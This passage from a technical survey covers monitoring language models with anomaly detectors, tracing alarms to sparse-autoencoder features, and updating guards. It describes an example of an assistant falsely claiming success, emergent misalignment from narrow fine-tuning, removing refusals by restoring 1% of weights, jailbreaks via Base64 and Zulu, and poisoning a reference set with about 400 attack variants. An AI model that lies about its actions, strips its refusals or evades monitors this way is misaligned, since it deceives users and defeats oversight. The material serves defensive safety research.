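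On the tabular data, RangeAD beat almost all its competitors on average even when the classifier was untrained. Neurons with random weights haven't learned any concepts, so a detector can work well even when the neurons it lists mean nothing to a person.

### Matryoshka attribution

The methods above explain a detector's score. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) try to find the parts of a language model that produce an output. Their method learns to rank these parts from pairs of inputs that lead to different answers. For the playlist case, a pair might be the conversation with the failed call and the same conversation with a successful one.

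In each training step, the method does the following:

1. Pick a pair of inputs and a random budget *k*, the number of parts to keep.
2. Turn each part's current ranking score s into a weight between 0 and 1, σ(s + c), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Choose the constant c so that the weights add up to *k*.
3. Run the model on the first input, but blend each part's output with its output on the second input. A part with weight 0.7 keeps 70% of its own value and takes 30% of the other.
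4. Measure how well the model still gives the first input's answer, and adjust the ranking scores to improve it.

If three parts have scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives them weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives them about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget and the order never changes, so the best set of ten parts always lies inside the best set of twenty. Developers can choose the size of the set after training.

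Arora and colleagues tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which uses four models and tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts, replaces all the others with their values from the second input, and measures faithfulness, which is how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. If the preference is 4 in the intact model, −4 with everything replaced and 2 with the top-ranked parts kept, the faithfulness is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. The main score is the area under the faithfulness curve as the share of parts kept rises from 0.1% to 100%.

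The method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, against 1.95 for the next best entry. A ranking that reproduced the intact model's preference at every set size would score only about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the selected parts favour the right answer much more strongly than the whole model does, probably because the ranking leaves out parts that oppose that answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness can far exceed 1 and that large sets dominate the score. They added a measure that rewards small sets which still give the right answer. On that measure, the standard version of their method was sometimes slightly behind integrated gradients.

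They also ranked SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B separately for each token, and gave the SAE's reconstruction error its own ranking score. The method also had the highest faithfulness score in this test.

In another experiment, they ranked the weight changes between the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the version trained to follow instructions. Restoring 1% of the weights to their base values removed most refusals of harmful requests. A measure of harmful compliance rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while the score on mathematics problems fell only from 81.0 to 79.5. With a gradient-based ranking and the same 1% limit, compliance reached 59.5 and the model lost much more of its ability to follow instructions. Their ranking could complement the method by Zhong and Raghunathan, who monitor the directions that fine-tuning changed most, whether or not those directions matter for the behaviour.

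The method makes more sense for several alarms that seem to have a common cause than for a single alarm. It learns one ranking for a whole set of input pairs, so to trace a single alarm, developers would first have to write many variations on the flagged case. It also requires training, which took 5,000 steps in the tests with SAE features, while a gradient requires one backward pass.

### From the token to the examples

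Developers can trace an alarm in stages, starting with the token that caused it. If the detector uses the highest score of any token, that score identifies the token. If it averages the activations, developers can divide a Mahalanobis distance exactly among the tokens, as they would among features. A detector that uses only the last token doesn't show where in the response the problem arose, but developers can score the response at successive tokens and look for a jump. They need to compare these scores with scores from approved responses at similar positions, because a detector fitted only to endings may score the middle of a sentence as unusual.

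The next step is to find the layer where the anomaly first appears. A feature that appears at layer 8 may still be visible in the residual stream at layer 25, where the detector found it. Developers can fit the same detector at several layers and convert the raw scores, which are not comparable between layers, to conformal p-values, which are. The earliest layer with a very low p-value is a good place to look. If the anomaly is already present in the first few layers, unusual wording is a likely cause. If it appears only later, it more probably involves how the model processed the words.

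At that token and layer, developers can divide the score among the features. They should examine the features with the largest shares, those that would lower the score most if set to their expected values, the rare features that the detector excluded, and the reconstruction error. As a quick check, they can set the top few features to their normal values and recompute the score. If it drops below the threshold, those features are enough to account for the alarm. If developers have to reset hundreds of features to get below the threshold, the alarm has no short explanation, and they shouldn't present the top three features as one.

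Finally, the developers can read the texts that activate each remaining feature. These should come from both approved and unreviewed conversations and include some that activate the feature about as strongly as the flagged case did, because the strongest examples can suggest too narrow a meaning. If the top feature in the playlist case is active whenever a function returns an error, even when the assistant reports the error honestly, the alarm was about the failed call. If the feature is active mainly when an assistant claims to have done something it hasn't, the alarm is much more worrying. Even then, the developers know only that the feature was active, and they have to change it while the model runs to find out whether it contributed to the lie.

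## Testing whether the named features caused the behaviour

A feature that contributes a large share of the anomaly score may only reflect a topic, language or format that is rare in the reference set. It may also be an effect of whatever caused the behaviour. In the playlist case, a feature for cheerful text may be active because the assistant is about to announce a success, and suppressing it would make the reply less cheerful without making it more honest.

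Recomputing the anomaly score without the feature can't show whether the feature caused the behaviour, because that changes only the detector's input. A causal test has to edit the feature inside the model, so that the change reaches the later layers, which produce the reply.

### Detectors that are right for the wrong reason

A detector can flag the right cases because of something unrelated to the failure. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's unintended gestures. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for it in three kinds of detector. They used altered images of digits and photographs of manufactured products, for which they knew which pixels were anomalous. For each detector, they calculated

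Clever Hans score = AUROC − explanation accuracy

Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the truly anomalous pixels and the pixels' shares of the anomaly score. A deep one-class detector identified defective toothbrushes with an AUROC of 0.964, but its Clever Hans score (AUROC minus explanation accuracy) was 0.76, so its explanation accuracy was only about 0.20. In a photograph of a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, an autoencoder's anomaly score came from fine details near the edge.

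A poor match could also mean that the method for dividing the score was faulty. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, provide stronger evidence because they changed the images and measured the effect. Their detector scored a product by its distance from the nearest images of intact products. The explanations showed that part of the score came from fine detail in the background. Switching to a resizing method that smooths out this detail improved image quality, but the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%. The work appeared in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

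Both studies attribute the problem more to the structure of the detectors than to the data. In high-dimensional spaces, for example, a case's distances from different approved examples become nearly equal. A detector based on those distances then mostly measures how far the case is from the average example, including differences that are irrelevant. Developers can't compute a Clever Hans score for activations because they can't mark in advance which entries should be anomalous, so they have to test by intervening instead.

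### Changing a feature while the model runs

Suppose feature *j* has strength z_j in the flagged case and adds the direction d_j to the activation. To change its strength to z′_j, developers replace the activation *a* with

a′ = a + (z′_j − z_j) d_j

This leaves the rest of the activation alone, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. A full test has four steps:

1. Remove the feature by setting z′_j to 0 wherever it is active, then sample many replies.
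2. Restore the feature to its average strength in similar approved cases. If the feature was weaker than usual in the flagged case, this step strengthens it.
3. Add the feature to a normal run in which the model could misbehave but doesn't. In the playlist case, this should be a conversation with a failed call that the assistant reports honestly. If the call had succeeded, a claim of success would be true.
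4. Repeat these edits with random features, changing the activation by the same distance at the same tokens.

The following results are invented.

| Conversation | Edit | Replies that falsely claim success |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | None | 80% |
| Flagged | Named feature removed | 15% |
| Flagged | Named feature restored to its reference value | 18% |
| Flagged | Each of 19 random features, edited by the same distance | 74% to 83% |
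| Honest | None | 2% |
| Honest | Named feature added | 45% |
| Honest | Each of 19 random features added | 1% to 4% |

If the named feature were no different from the random ones, its chance of producing the largest of the twenty effects would be only 1 in 20. The results therefore suggest that the model relied on this feature when it lied, and that the feature can produce the same lie elsewhere.

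These steps don't show why the feature was active. A feature that prepares the words "your playlist is ready" could pass every step even though whatever made the model disregard the error came earlier. Developers can look for that earlier cause by repeating the test on features from lower layers.

Other combinations of results support weaker conclusions:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Removal lowers the anomaly score but doesn't change the behaviour | The feature is probably a by-product, unless another feature does the same job |
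| Removal stops the behaviour, and so do random edits | The edits may simply be damaging the model |
| Removal stops the behaviour, but addition doesn't produce it | The model needs the feature here, together with something else |
| Addition produces the behaviour, but removal doesn't stop it | The feature can cause the behaviour, but the flagged case had another cause or a backup |

The comparison with random features depends on the size of the edit. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares removing features tied to a single token with removing random features of similar strength at the same positions. Removing the random features had almost no effect on the model's predictions.

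*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) tested much larger edits on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. The edits moved activations by 1,000 units, while the average activation was about 1,577 units long. At that size, even edits in random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by a third. If the random edit used for comparison is smaller than the feature edit, the feature can therefore look special only because its edit was larger.

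Developers should also check what else the edit changes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which uses toy models, divides the change in the target by the average change in everything else. A ratio near 1 means the edit affects the target about as much as everything else. For the playlist assistant, developers could check whether removing the feature changes its answers about train times.

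### Redundancy and compensation

Suppose a model lies whenever at least one of two features exceeds 1, and both are at 3. Removing both features stops the lie, but removing only one doesn't, so someone who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither caused it.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a real example of this. They chose three features related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left the model's recipes and car instructions intact. When they suppressed all three, the model wrote sentences with placeholders where the content should have been. A strict automatic check found placeholders in 7 of 72 replies with all three features suppressed, compared with 6 of 2,400 replies after random edits of about the same size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suggest that when they suppressed only one feature, the others compensated.

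Developers can't test every combination, since 20 candidate features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It takes fewer tests to remove all the candidates at once and, if the behaviour stops, put them back one at a time. But removing more features requires a larger random edit for comparison and is more likely to damage the model.

### Strength, direction and damage

One of the three features had seemed to represent AI disclaimers because it was most active in text where a model explains that it is only an AI. When asked about itself, Qwen3-1.7B normally gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of replies. Adding 500 units of the feature made the model write like a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of these replies were fully coherent. With 1,000 units, the disclaimers disappeared. Developers who tested only one strength could misjudge what the feature does.

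Effects also vary between prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which adding a feature sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.

A programming mistake can make a feature's measured effect zero. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the code at first pushed a feature in the wrong direction. The toy model's final step replaces negative numbers with zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0 even though the feature did have an effect. Testing both directions would expose such a mistake.

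Damage to the model can make a test look successful, because a model that can no longer write sentences also stops making false claims about a playlist. The usual automatic checks for damage look for repeated phrases and unusual lengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that these checks detected no damage in some tests where the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. Developers should therefore count honest replies as well as false ones. If removing a feature reduces false claims from 80% to 15%, honest reports of the error should rise by about as much.

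### OpenAI's persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used interventions to study emergent misalignment, a known failure in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more broadly. In one case, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

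Wang and colleagues searched for the responsible features in four steps:

1. They ran 44 test prompts through the original model and nine misaligned versions, and recorded the activity of 2.1 million SAE features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen after fine-tuning, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each of these to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misbehaviour.
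4. For each of the 40, they found the greatest strength at which no more than 10% of the replies were incoherent. They then selected the ten features that controlled misbehaviour most strongly.

Adding these features made the original model misbehave, and subtracting them reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. These results are much better evidence of causation than the ranking by rise in activation alone. Of the ten features that controlled misbehaviour most strongly, the strongest ranked tenth by rise in activation, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd.

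Wang and colleagues call the most powerful feature the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to GPT-4o made the model answer in the style of a comic villain and recommend breaking the law more often, but did not increase factual errors. Other features, including one for sarcasm, did increase factual errors, so no single feature accounted for all the misbehaviour.

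The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across the synthetic training sets. The activation also increased when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. But the feature was not very active in models fine-tuned on text written by people, and some of those models also gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned. Those answers were often nearly incoherent, so Wang and colleagues think they came mostly from a different problem, but a monitor based only on this feature would still have missed them.

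Features that weaken can also affect behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Several relate to a helpful assistant, and interventions linked them to good behaviour. A test that only removes unusually active features would miss them, which is another reason to restore features to their reference values.

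### Ranking features by attribution

The features that change most between two models need not cause the behaviour, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried a different ranking. They used a single model that sometimes gave a good reply and sometimes a bad one to the same prompt. For each reply, they used a version of attribution patching to estimate how much less likely it would become if a feature returned to its average level:

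δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here *d* is the feature's direction, *a* is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the loss. The loss is high when the model gives the reply a low probability.

Suppose the activation is 3 units above average along *d*. If the gradient along *d* is −0.5 for the bad reply, δ is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so returning the feature to its average would make the bad reply less likely. If the gradient is 0.2 for the good reply, its δ is −0.6. The difference is 2.1, which suggests that the feature makes the bad reply more likely relative to the good one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this difference over tokens and pairs of replies, then kept the 100 features with the highest averages.

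They tested the ranking in two cases. One used 35 pairs of replies from a model trained on wrong health information, and the other used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. For comparison, they selected 100 features by the difference in activation between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They then added or subtracted each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new replies.

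In both cases, ranking features by attribution found more that could increase or reduce the bad behaviour than ranking them by difference in activation, and the average effect was larger. Both rankings found some features whose effects were outside the typical range for random features. The advantage of attribution is unsurprising, because it estimates a feature's effect on the reply, while a difference in activation does not. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect this advantage to grow when fine-tuning teaches a model many things at once, since more features will then change for unrelated reasons.

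The same feature ranked first in both cases. GPT-5 described it as long political argument, based on the texts that activated it most. When the researchers added it to a model, the replies became provocative and aggressive, often with violent language. It had the strongest effect of any feature tested in either case, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. Developers who relied on GPT-5's first description might have dismissed the feature as reflecting only the topic of the text.

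Both OpenAI studies started from known misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues had test prompts that produced it and a grader that recognised it. They also ranked features using the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts, and the toxic persona feature still came 58th. But they still needed the known misbehaviour for the steering tests, so attribution requires replies that someone has already sorted into good and bad.

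A one-class alarm gives developers only one case that looks unusual. They could sample more replies to the flagged prompt and sort them into pairs, but they would first have to decide what was wrong with the original reply. If every sample shows the same behaviour, there are no pairs to compare.

### An audit of explanations for insider threats

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) tests explanations of a one-class detector for employees who misuse their access, for example by copying confidential files. Angdembay fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on simulated activity logs from workers with no recorded misuse. The anomaly score for a worker's day is the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

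Each log contains a profile of the worker and a record of their activity. The detector separated days of misuse from normal days with an AUROC of 0.663 when it scored both parts and 0.843 when it scored only the activity, so the profile had added noise.

The profile affected the result even when it was excluded from the score. Replacing a day's profile with another worker's raised the fine-tuned model's loss on the same activity by about 0.15 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), but hardly changed the loss of the model before fine-tuning. Part of an alarm could therefore reflect who the worker was.

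To explain the alarms, Angdembay chose five SAE features that were more active on the misuse days of 35 insiders than in logs from non-insiders. For one feature, 83% of the activation among those insiders came from a single person. In another dataset, changing the comparison group replaced many of the selected features.

Angdembay then removed the five features on the days of 35 other insiders. If the features had produced the high scores, removing them should have lowered the scores. Instead, the loss on activity rose by 0.0044 nats per token (95% interval 0.0018 to 0.0073). The rise was almost as large when compared with the effect of removing five other active features.

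The model therefore used the features to predict activity, but they didn't make the misuse days look anomalous. Removing them also had a smaller effect on misuse days than on matched normal days. In an earlier version of the analysis, inserting feature values from ordinary workers seemed to "repair" predictions on misuse days, but this result disappeared in the corrected data.

### Choosing the control after seeing the result

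Angdembay's main contribution concerns the control, which should change the activation as similarly as possible to removing the named features while leaving those features alone. Finding the most similar edit requires deciding how much a change in each neuron counts. One standard rule counts all neurons equally, and another counts each neuron relative to its typical size.

Let θ be the effect of the removal minus the effect of the control, and let c_i be the rate at which θ changes with the logarithm of neuron *i*'s weight in the rule. The tipping radius estimates how far the weights must move to eliminate the difference:

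r* = 2|θ| / Σ_i |c_i|

Suppose θ is 1 and the three rates are 3, −2 and −1. The radius is 2/6, or one third. Lowering the first logarithm by one sixth and raising the other two by one sixth changes θ by −3/6 − 2/6 − 1/6 = −1, which reduces the effect to zero. The neurons' relative weights change by a factor of only about 1.4.

Angdembay measured the radius in 34 runs covering seven language models, some of them detectors and others publicly available general models. In 33 runs, the radius was at most 18% of the distance between the two standard rules. Changing the rule by that amount in the least favourable direction removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. Random changes of the same size usually altered the effect by at most 11%, but by up to 27.5% in detectors whose effects were small or hard to measure.

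Switching between the standard rules usually didn't change the sign of the effect, and someone has to know the outcome to find the harmful direction, so these results don't mean that an honest choice of control is likely to reverse the conclusion. But an analyst could try many reasonable-looking controls and report the one that gives the desired answer. Angdembay recommends fixing the rule in advance and reporting the tipping radius and the group used to select the features.

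### From an alarm to a confirmed cause

No study appears to have traced a one-class alarm to a confirmed cause in a language model. Angdembay's study comes closest, but it used labelled incidents to choose the features and found no cause specific to misuse. The model it edited was also the detector, so even a positive result would have explained the anomaly score, not the behaviour that the detector was monitoring. The OpenAI studies found features with causal effects on a model's behaviour, but they did not start from an anomaly detector's alarm.

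Researchers could test the whole process on the quirky models by Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule for Bob. They would fit a detector only to the model's answers to Alice, then trace the first alarm raised by an answer to Bob. Before editing anything, they would write down the suspected features, the edit strengths to try and the random controls. They know the faulty rule but not which features carry it, so they would test whether restoring the suspected features makes the model answer Bob as it answers Alice, without changing its answers to Alice.

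## Deciding whether new behaviour is harmless

Developers may know which features caused an alarm and still not know whether anything is wrong, because harmless behaviour can also be new. To measure this problem, Chen and colleagues tested their detectors on two collections of harmless texts absent from the reference set. These were HellaSwag (10,042 short passages to complete) and the helpful part of HH-RLHF (43,835 examples).

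The threshold was set to flag 5% of familiar safe cases. The table gives the results for FREQMASK-KM before and after a correction that uses a small number of labels.

| Model | New harmless texts flagged: before | After | Unsafe cases flagged: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 1.2% | 5.1% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 1.5% | 13.7% | 91.3% |
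| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% | 4.1% | 29.5% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 68.1% |

Before the correction, the detector flagged new harmless texts more often than unsafe ones on five of the six models. This is likely because the reference set included the safe parts of the benchmarks that supplied the unsafe cases, so the unsafe cases may have resembled the reference set in format and subject more than the new texts did. Recall on Llama 3 is far below the 45.7% in the main test, probably because these figures pool all the unsafe cases instead of averaging across the three categories.

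When the new texts were counted among the safe cases, FREQMASK-KM's AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750. LEARNEDMASK-LORA scored 0.308 to 0.476, worse than chance on every model. These figures depend on how many new texts the tester adds, so the false-positive rates in the table are easier to interpret.

Chen and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms may loosen the threshold, which also lets more unsafe cases through. They don't recommend replacing supervised safety systems with these detectors.

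### Correcting the score in each cluster

The correction leaves the detector unchanged and adjusts only its scores. If a case belongs to cluster c and has the anomaly score s(x), its new score is

g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c

Each cluster has its own slope a_c and offset b_c, but one threshold applies to all the new scores. Using the same positive slope and offset for every cluster would not help, because the cases would stay in the same order.

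Suppose a harmless recipe scores 9 in a cluster of recipes, and a dangerous request scores 6 in another cluster. The detector ranks the recipe as more anomalous. If both clusters have a slope of 1, and the offsets are −10 for the recipe cluster and −2 for the other, the recipe's new score is −1 and the request's is 4, so the request correctly ranks higher.

This works because new harmless texts and unsafe texts gather in different clusters. Each model had 50 to 200 clusters, but half of the unsafe texts fell in just two to nine of them, and half of the new harmless texts fell in one to three. These two sets of clusters did not overlap on any model.

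Chen and colleagues fit the slopes and offsets in three steps:

1. Label 1% of the unsafe cases and 1% of the new harmless texts, and add half of the familiar safe cases. Weight each group so that it counts in proportion to its full size.
2. Fit one slope and one offset to all these cases by logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a case is unsafe.
3. Refit both numbers in each cluster, with a penalty for moving away from the overall values. A cluster with few labels stays close to those values, and a cluster with none keeps them.

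A cluster's slope can be negative. This repairs clusters in which unsafe cases lie closer to the centre than safe ones do.

With 1% of the labels, AUROC rose to 0.962–0.986 for FREQMASK-KM and 0.976–0.990 for LEARNEDMASK-LORA. A supervised probe scored 0.953–0.981 in the same test. The correction also helped with far fewer labels, with FREQMASK-KM reaching 0.730–0.892 from about ten labelled unsafe cases.

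The corrected method is no longer strictly one-class, because it learns from labelled unsafe cases. One per cent of the unsafe collection is about 3,100 examples, and developers have no examples of a failure that nobody has seen. The test used the same two harmless collections and the same kinds of unsafe case as the calibration, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a third harmless collection or a new kind of attack.

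The offset also makes every request in a cluster rank as more or less suspicious. In the example, a dangerous request grouped with the recipes would need an original score of 14 to rank equally with the one that scored 6 in another cluster. Developers should therefore test the correction on harmful cases that resemble the new harmless ones.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues ran a similar test for MOOD on 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. They kept the threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The recall figures below are the published averages, which include familiar kinds of unsafe conversations.

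| Monitor, built on Gemma 2 9B | Harmless Swahili flagged | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| Ensemble of guard models | 0.0% | 37.1% |
| Guard model with perplexity | 10.9% | 43.1% |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% | 44.8% |
| Guard model with both | 97.8% | 45.7% |
| Instruction-tuned model, rating against principles | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| Guard model with the instruction-tuned model's uncertainty | 1.1% | 41.2% |
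| Guard model with Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili conversations | 7.6% | 44.8% |

Mahalanobis distance raised the guard model's recall by six percentage points but made the monitor nearly unusable in Swahili. The instruction-tuned model's uncertainty raised recall by less than half as much but caused hardly any false alarms, so it may be the better choice for a service with users in many languages.

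Adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector removed most of the false alarms without reducing average recall. A simple calculation suggests why so few were enough. Suppose the N reference cases have variance v in some direction, and new cases lie at a distance D from the mean in that direction. If developers add m of them, the squared Mahalanobis distance of another such case, measured in that direction, becomes approximately

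d² = D² / (v + mD²/N)

which is always less than N/m. With N = 40,000, v = 0.01 and D = 10, the squared distance is 10,000 before the addition and about 1,670 after adding 20 cases. Feng and colleagues give 50 to 100 as the typical range of Mahalanobis distances, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so this direction alone would no longer make a case stand out.

The formula doesn't distinguish harmless cases from harmful ones. A dangerous conversation in Swahili also becomes less anomalous, and MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations with which to measure how much recall the monitor loses. Without them, the guard model's rate of 0.0% is also hard to interpret, because a model that called everything in Swahili safe would get the same result. Attackers do use translation, and *AdaptiveGuard* includes harmful requests in Zulu among the ten jailbreak types it tests.

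### What to do after an alarm

The reviewer should first look at the whole case and the features that raised its score. These features show what to check, but the reviewer needs a separate standard to decide whether the behaviour is harmful. For the playlist assistant, the reviewer could use the function's log and a rule that the assistant must report failures. For the nanobot defence of the diamond, the reviewer would look inside the vault. A guard model can help to sort the alarms, but its judgement is least reliable on unfamiliar cases, which make up most of the alarms.

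There are then three possible decisions:

- **Reject the case.** If the assistant claimed success after a failed call, the case stays out of the reference set and becomes a test case for future detectors.
- **Add it to the reference set.** If the assistant reported the failure honestly, the behaviour belongs to the job that the developers already approved. They should collect several independent examples, because one case may have accidental features of its own.
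- **Open a new reference class.** If the playlist assistant begins to book concert tickets, its behaviour may be harmless, but it involves payments and needs different checks. Developers should decide whether they want the assistant to do this job before they approve any examples of it.

If the reviewer can't tell whether the behaviour is harmful, they should leave the case out of the detector's normal examples. Leaving out a harmless case causes some further false alarms, but including a harmful one makes the detector less likely to flag others like it.

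Adding harmless behaviour to the training data can still weaken the detector. Honest reports of failed calls make error messages less unusual in that data, and the error message was what made the playlist lie stand out. Before using the updated detector, developers should test it on false claims of success that follow the same kinds of error. If it no longer catches these claims, developers need a detector that responds to the combination of an error and a claim of success, or a guard model trained on such lies.

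### One broad class or several narrow ones

A single reference class for everything a model does is easy to set up, but an action that is normal in one context then counts as normal in all of them. Office assistants routinely send email, so a broad reference class would contain many examples of it. Compared with a reference class for a mathematics tutor, any email would be unusual, including the one in MOOD that leaks a user's data.

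Narrow classes also allow a separate threshold for each job. The single threshold that Chen and colleagues used on Llama 3 would cause constant false alarms for users whose work fell in one of the few high-scoring clusters.

Calibrating each class separately requires a lot of data. At 999 cases per class, a service with 100 jobs would need about 100,000 calibration cases, plus the cases used to fit the detectors.

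Developers also need a reliable way to assign each case to a class. If they accept a case whenever any of the classes would accept it, every new class gives a bad case another chance to pass. If they assign cases by their wording, an attacker can describe a data theft as office work. Developers can assign cases more safely by something the user can't change, such as which product is running or which software functions it may call.

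A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed list of jobs, so narrow classes can cover only part of its use. Developers could define narrow classes for common jobs and for jobs that give the model access to money, private data or other systems. The remaining conversations would need a broad class with a guard model, and developers should expect more false alarms or lower recall in those conversations.

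### Updating a guard after alarms

Feng and colleagues propose returning harmless anomalies to the training data so that the detector stops flagging them. *AdaptiveGuard* also learns from alarms, but in its tests the alarms were triggered by attacks. Researchers at two Australian universities and the toll-road operator Transurban developed it with an assistant for toll-road customers in mind.

The system is a small guard model based on GPT-2. The researchers trained it on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, and used another 17,176 jailbreak prompts to teach it to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. It is therefore not a one-class method. It works as follows:

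1. Measure the Mahalanobis distance from the prompt's average activation to the centre of the safe prompts and to the centre of the unsafe ones, and keep the smaller distance.
2. Raise an alarm if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training prompts' distances.
3. After an alarm, update the guard on that prompt with LoRA.

The detector caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply about 33 false alarms on the 954 familiar prompts, or roughly 3.5% of them. The threshold should have flagged about 1% of familiar prompts, but the researchers set it on the training prompts instead of held-out ones.

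They then updated the guard on 992 jailbreaks that the detector had caught, leaving out 50 of each type for testing. The guard reached its best result on a new type after a median of two updates, compared with four for Meta's Llama Guard. Harmful requests encoded in Base64 or written in Zulu took longer to learn.

The effect on familiar prompts is less clear. The researchers report an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, of about 0.85 with LoRA and 0.80 when they retrained the whole model. If the score treats unsafe prompts as the ones to find, a guard that blocked all 954 familiar prompts would also get 0.80, because 640 of them are unsafe. The fully retrained guard may therefore have learned to block nearly everything. Publishing the share of safe prompts that each guard blocked would show whether it did.

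Every prompt used for the updates was harmful, so *AdaptiveGuard* shows that a guard can learn new attacks quickly, but not that it can learn to accept new legitimate requests. If a customer's question about a new kind of toll discount raised an alarm and the system treated it as an attack, the update would teach the guard to block similar questions. Someone has to label the question as harmful or harmless before the system learns from it.

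### Bad cases in the reference set

Returning harmless cases to the reference set carries the opposite risk, that a reviewer may approve a bad one. Keenan and colleagues tested how such contamination affects their method, which correlates changes in loss between a new case and trusted ones. They used a backdoored classifier of small photographs and added images with a backdoor trigger to the trusted set. The table gives the AUROC for two ways of combining the correlations.

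| Images with a trigger in the trusted set | Average over all trusted images | Highest average for any class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger as in the test | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

Detection declined gradually because each trusted image has only a small effect on an average. Suppose a triggered image has a correlation of 0.1 with clean images and 0.9 with other triggered ones. If 5% of the trusted images are triggered, its average correlation with the trusted set rises only from 0.1 to 0.14. The second method's detection declined more, probably because the triggered images all had the attacker's chosen label and so made up a larger share of one class than of the whole set.

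This is encouraging, but the test covered one attack on an image classifier and measured only AUROC, not recall at a strict threshold.

Contamination with a different trigger did almost no harm, which suggests that a bad case admitted to the reference set mainly hides similar failures. *IMPACT* (2026), a study of anomalies in time series, describes the same pattern, in which methods that treat contaminated training data as normal tend to miss anomalies that resemble the contamination. The share of bad cases can therefore be a poor measure of the danger. If 0.1% of a large reference set is bad, the effect may be small when those cases are unrelated but serious when they are all versions of one attack.

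The formula for the Swahili example shows how this could happen with Mahalanobis distance. Two similar bad cases in a reference set of 40,000 limit the squared distance in their direction to 20,000, which is still high enough to trigger an alarm. Twenty such cases limit it to 2,000. If reviewers wrongly approve 5% of bad cases, an attacker would need to submit about 400 variants to get 20 approved.

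Other detectors have different weaknesses. A single bad case in the reference set can make a detector that accepts everything close to any reference example accept similar bad cases. If the set contains a large group of similar bad cases, FREQMASK-KM may give them their own cluster, and new cases of the same kind would then lie close to an approved centre.

A system is easier to attack if it updates itself during use. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes earlier research on industrial equipment that identified such updating as the main point of attack. Developers can also spread contamination themselves. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that generating variations on normal examples can broaden a reference set but may also copy the bad cases already in it. Developers should therefore clean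 the set before expanding it.

### Gradual widening and outdated thresholds

A reference class can also become too broad without any single bad decision. Suppose a detector accepts every case within a distance of 1 from any reference example. A reviewer approves a case at a distance of 1.2, and it becomes a new reference example. The next approved case lies 1.2 beyond that one, and so on. After ten such approvals, the detector accepts cases up to 13 units from the original example, although each approved case was only 0.2 outside the boundary at the time.

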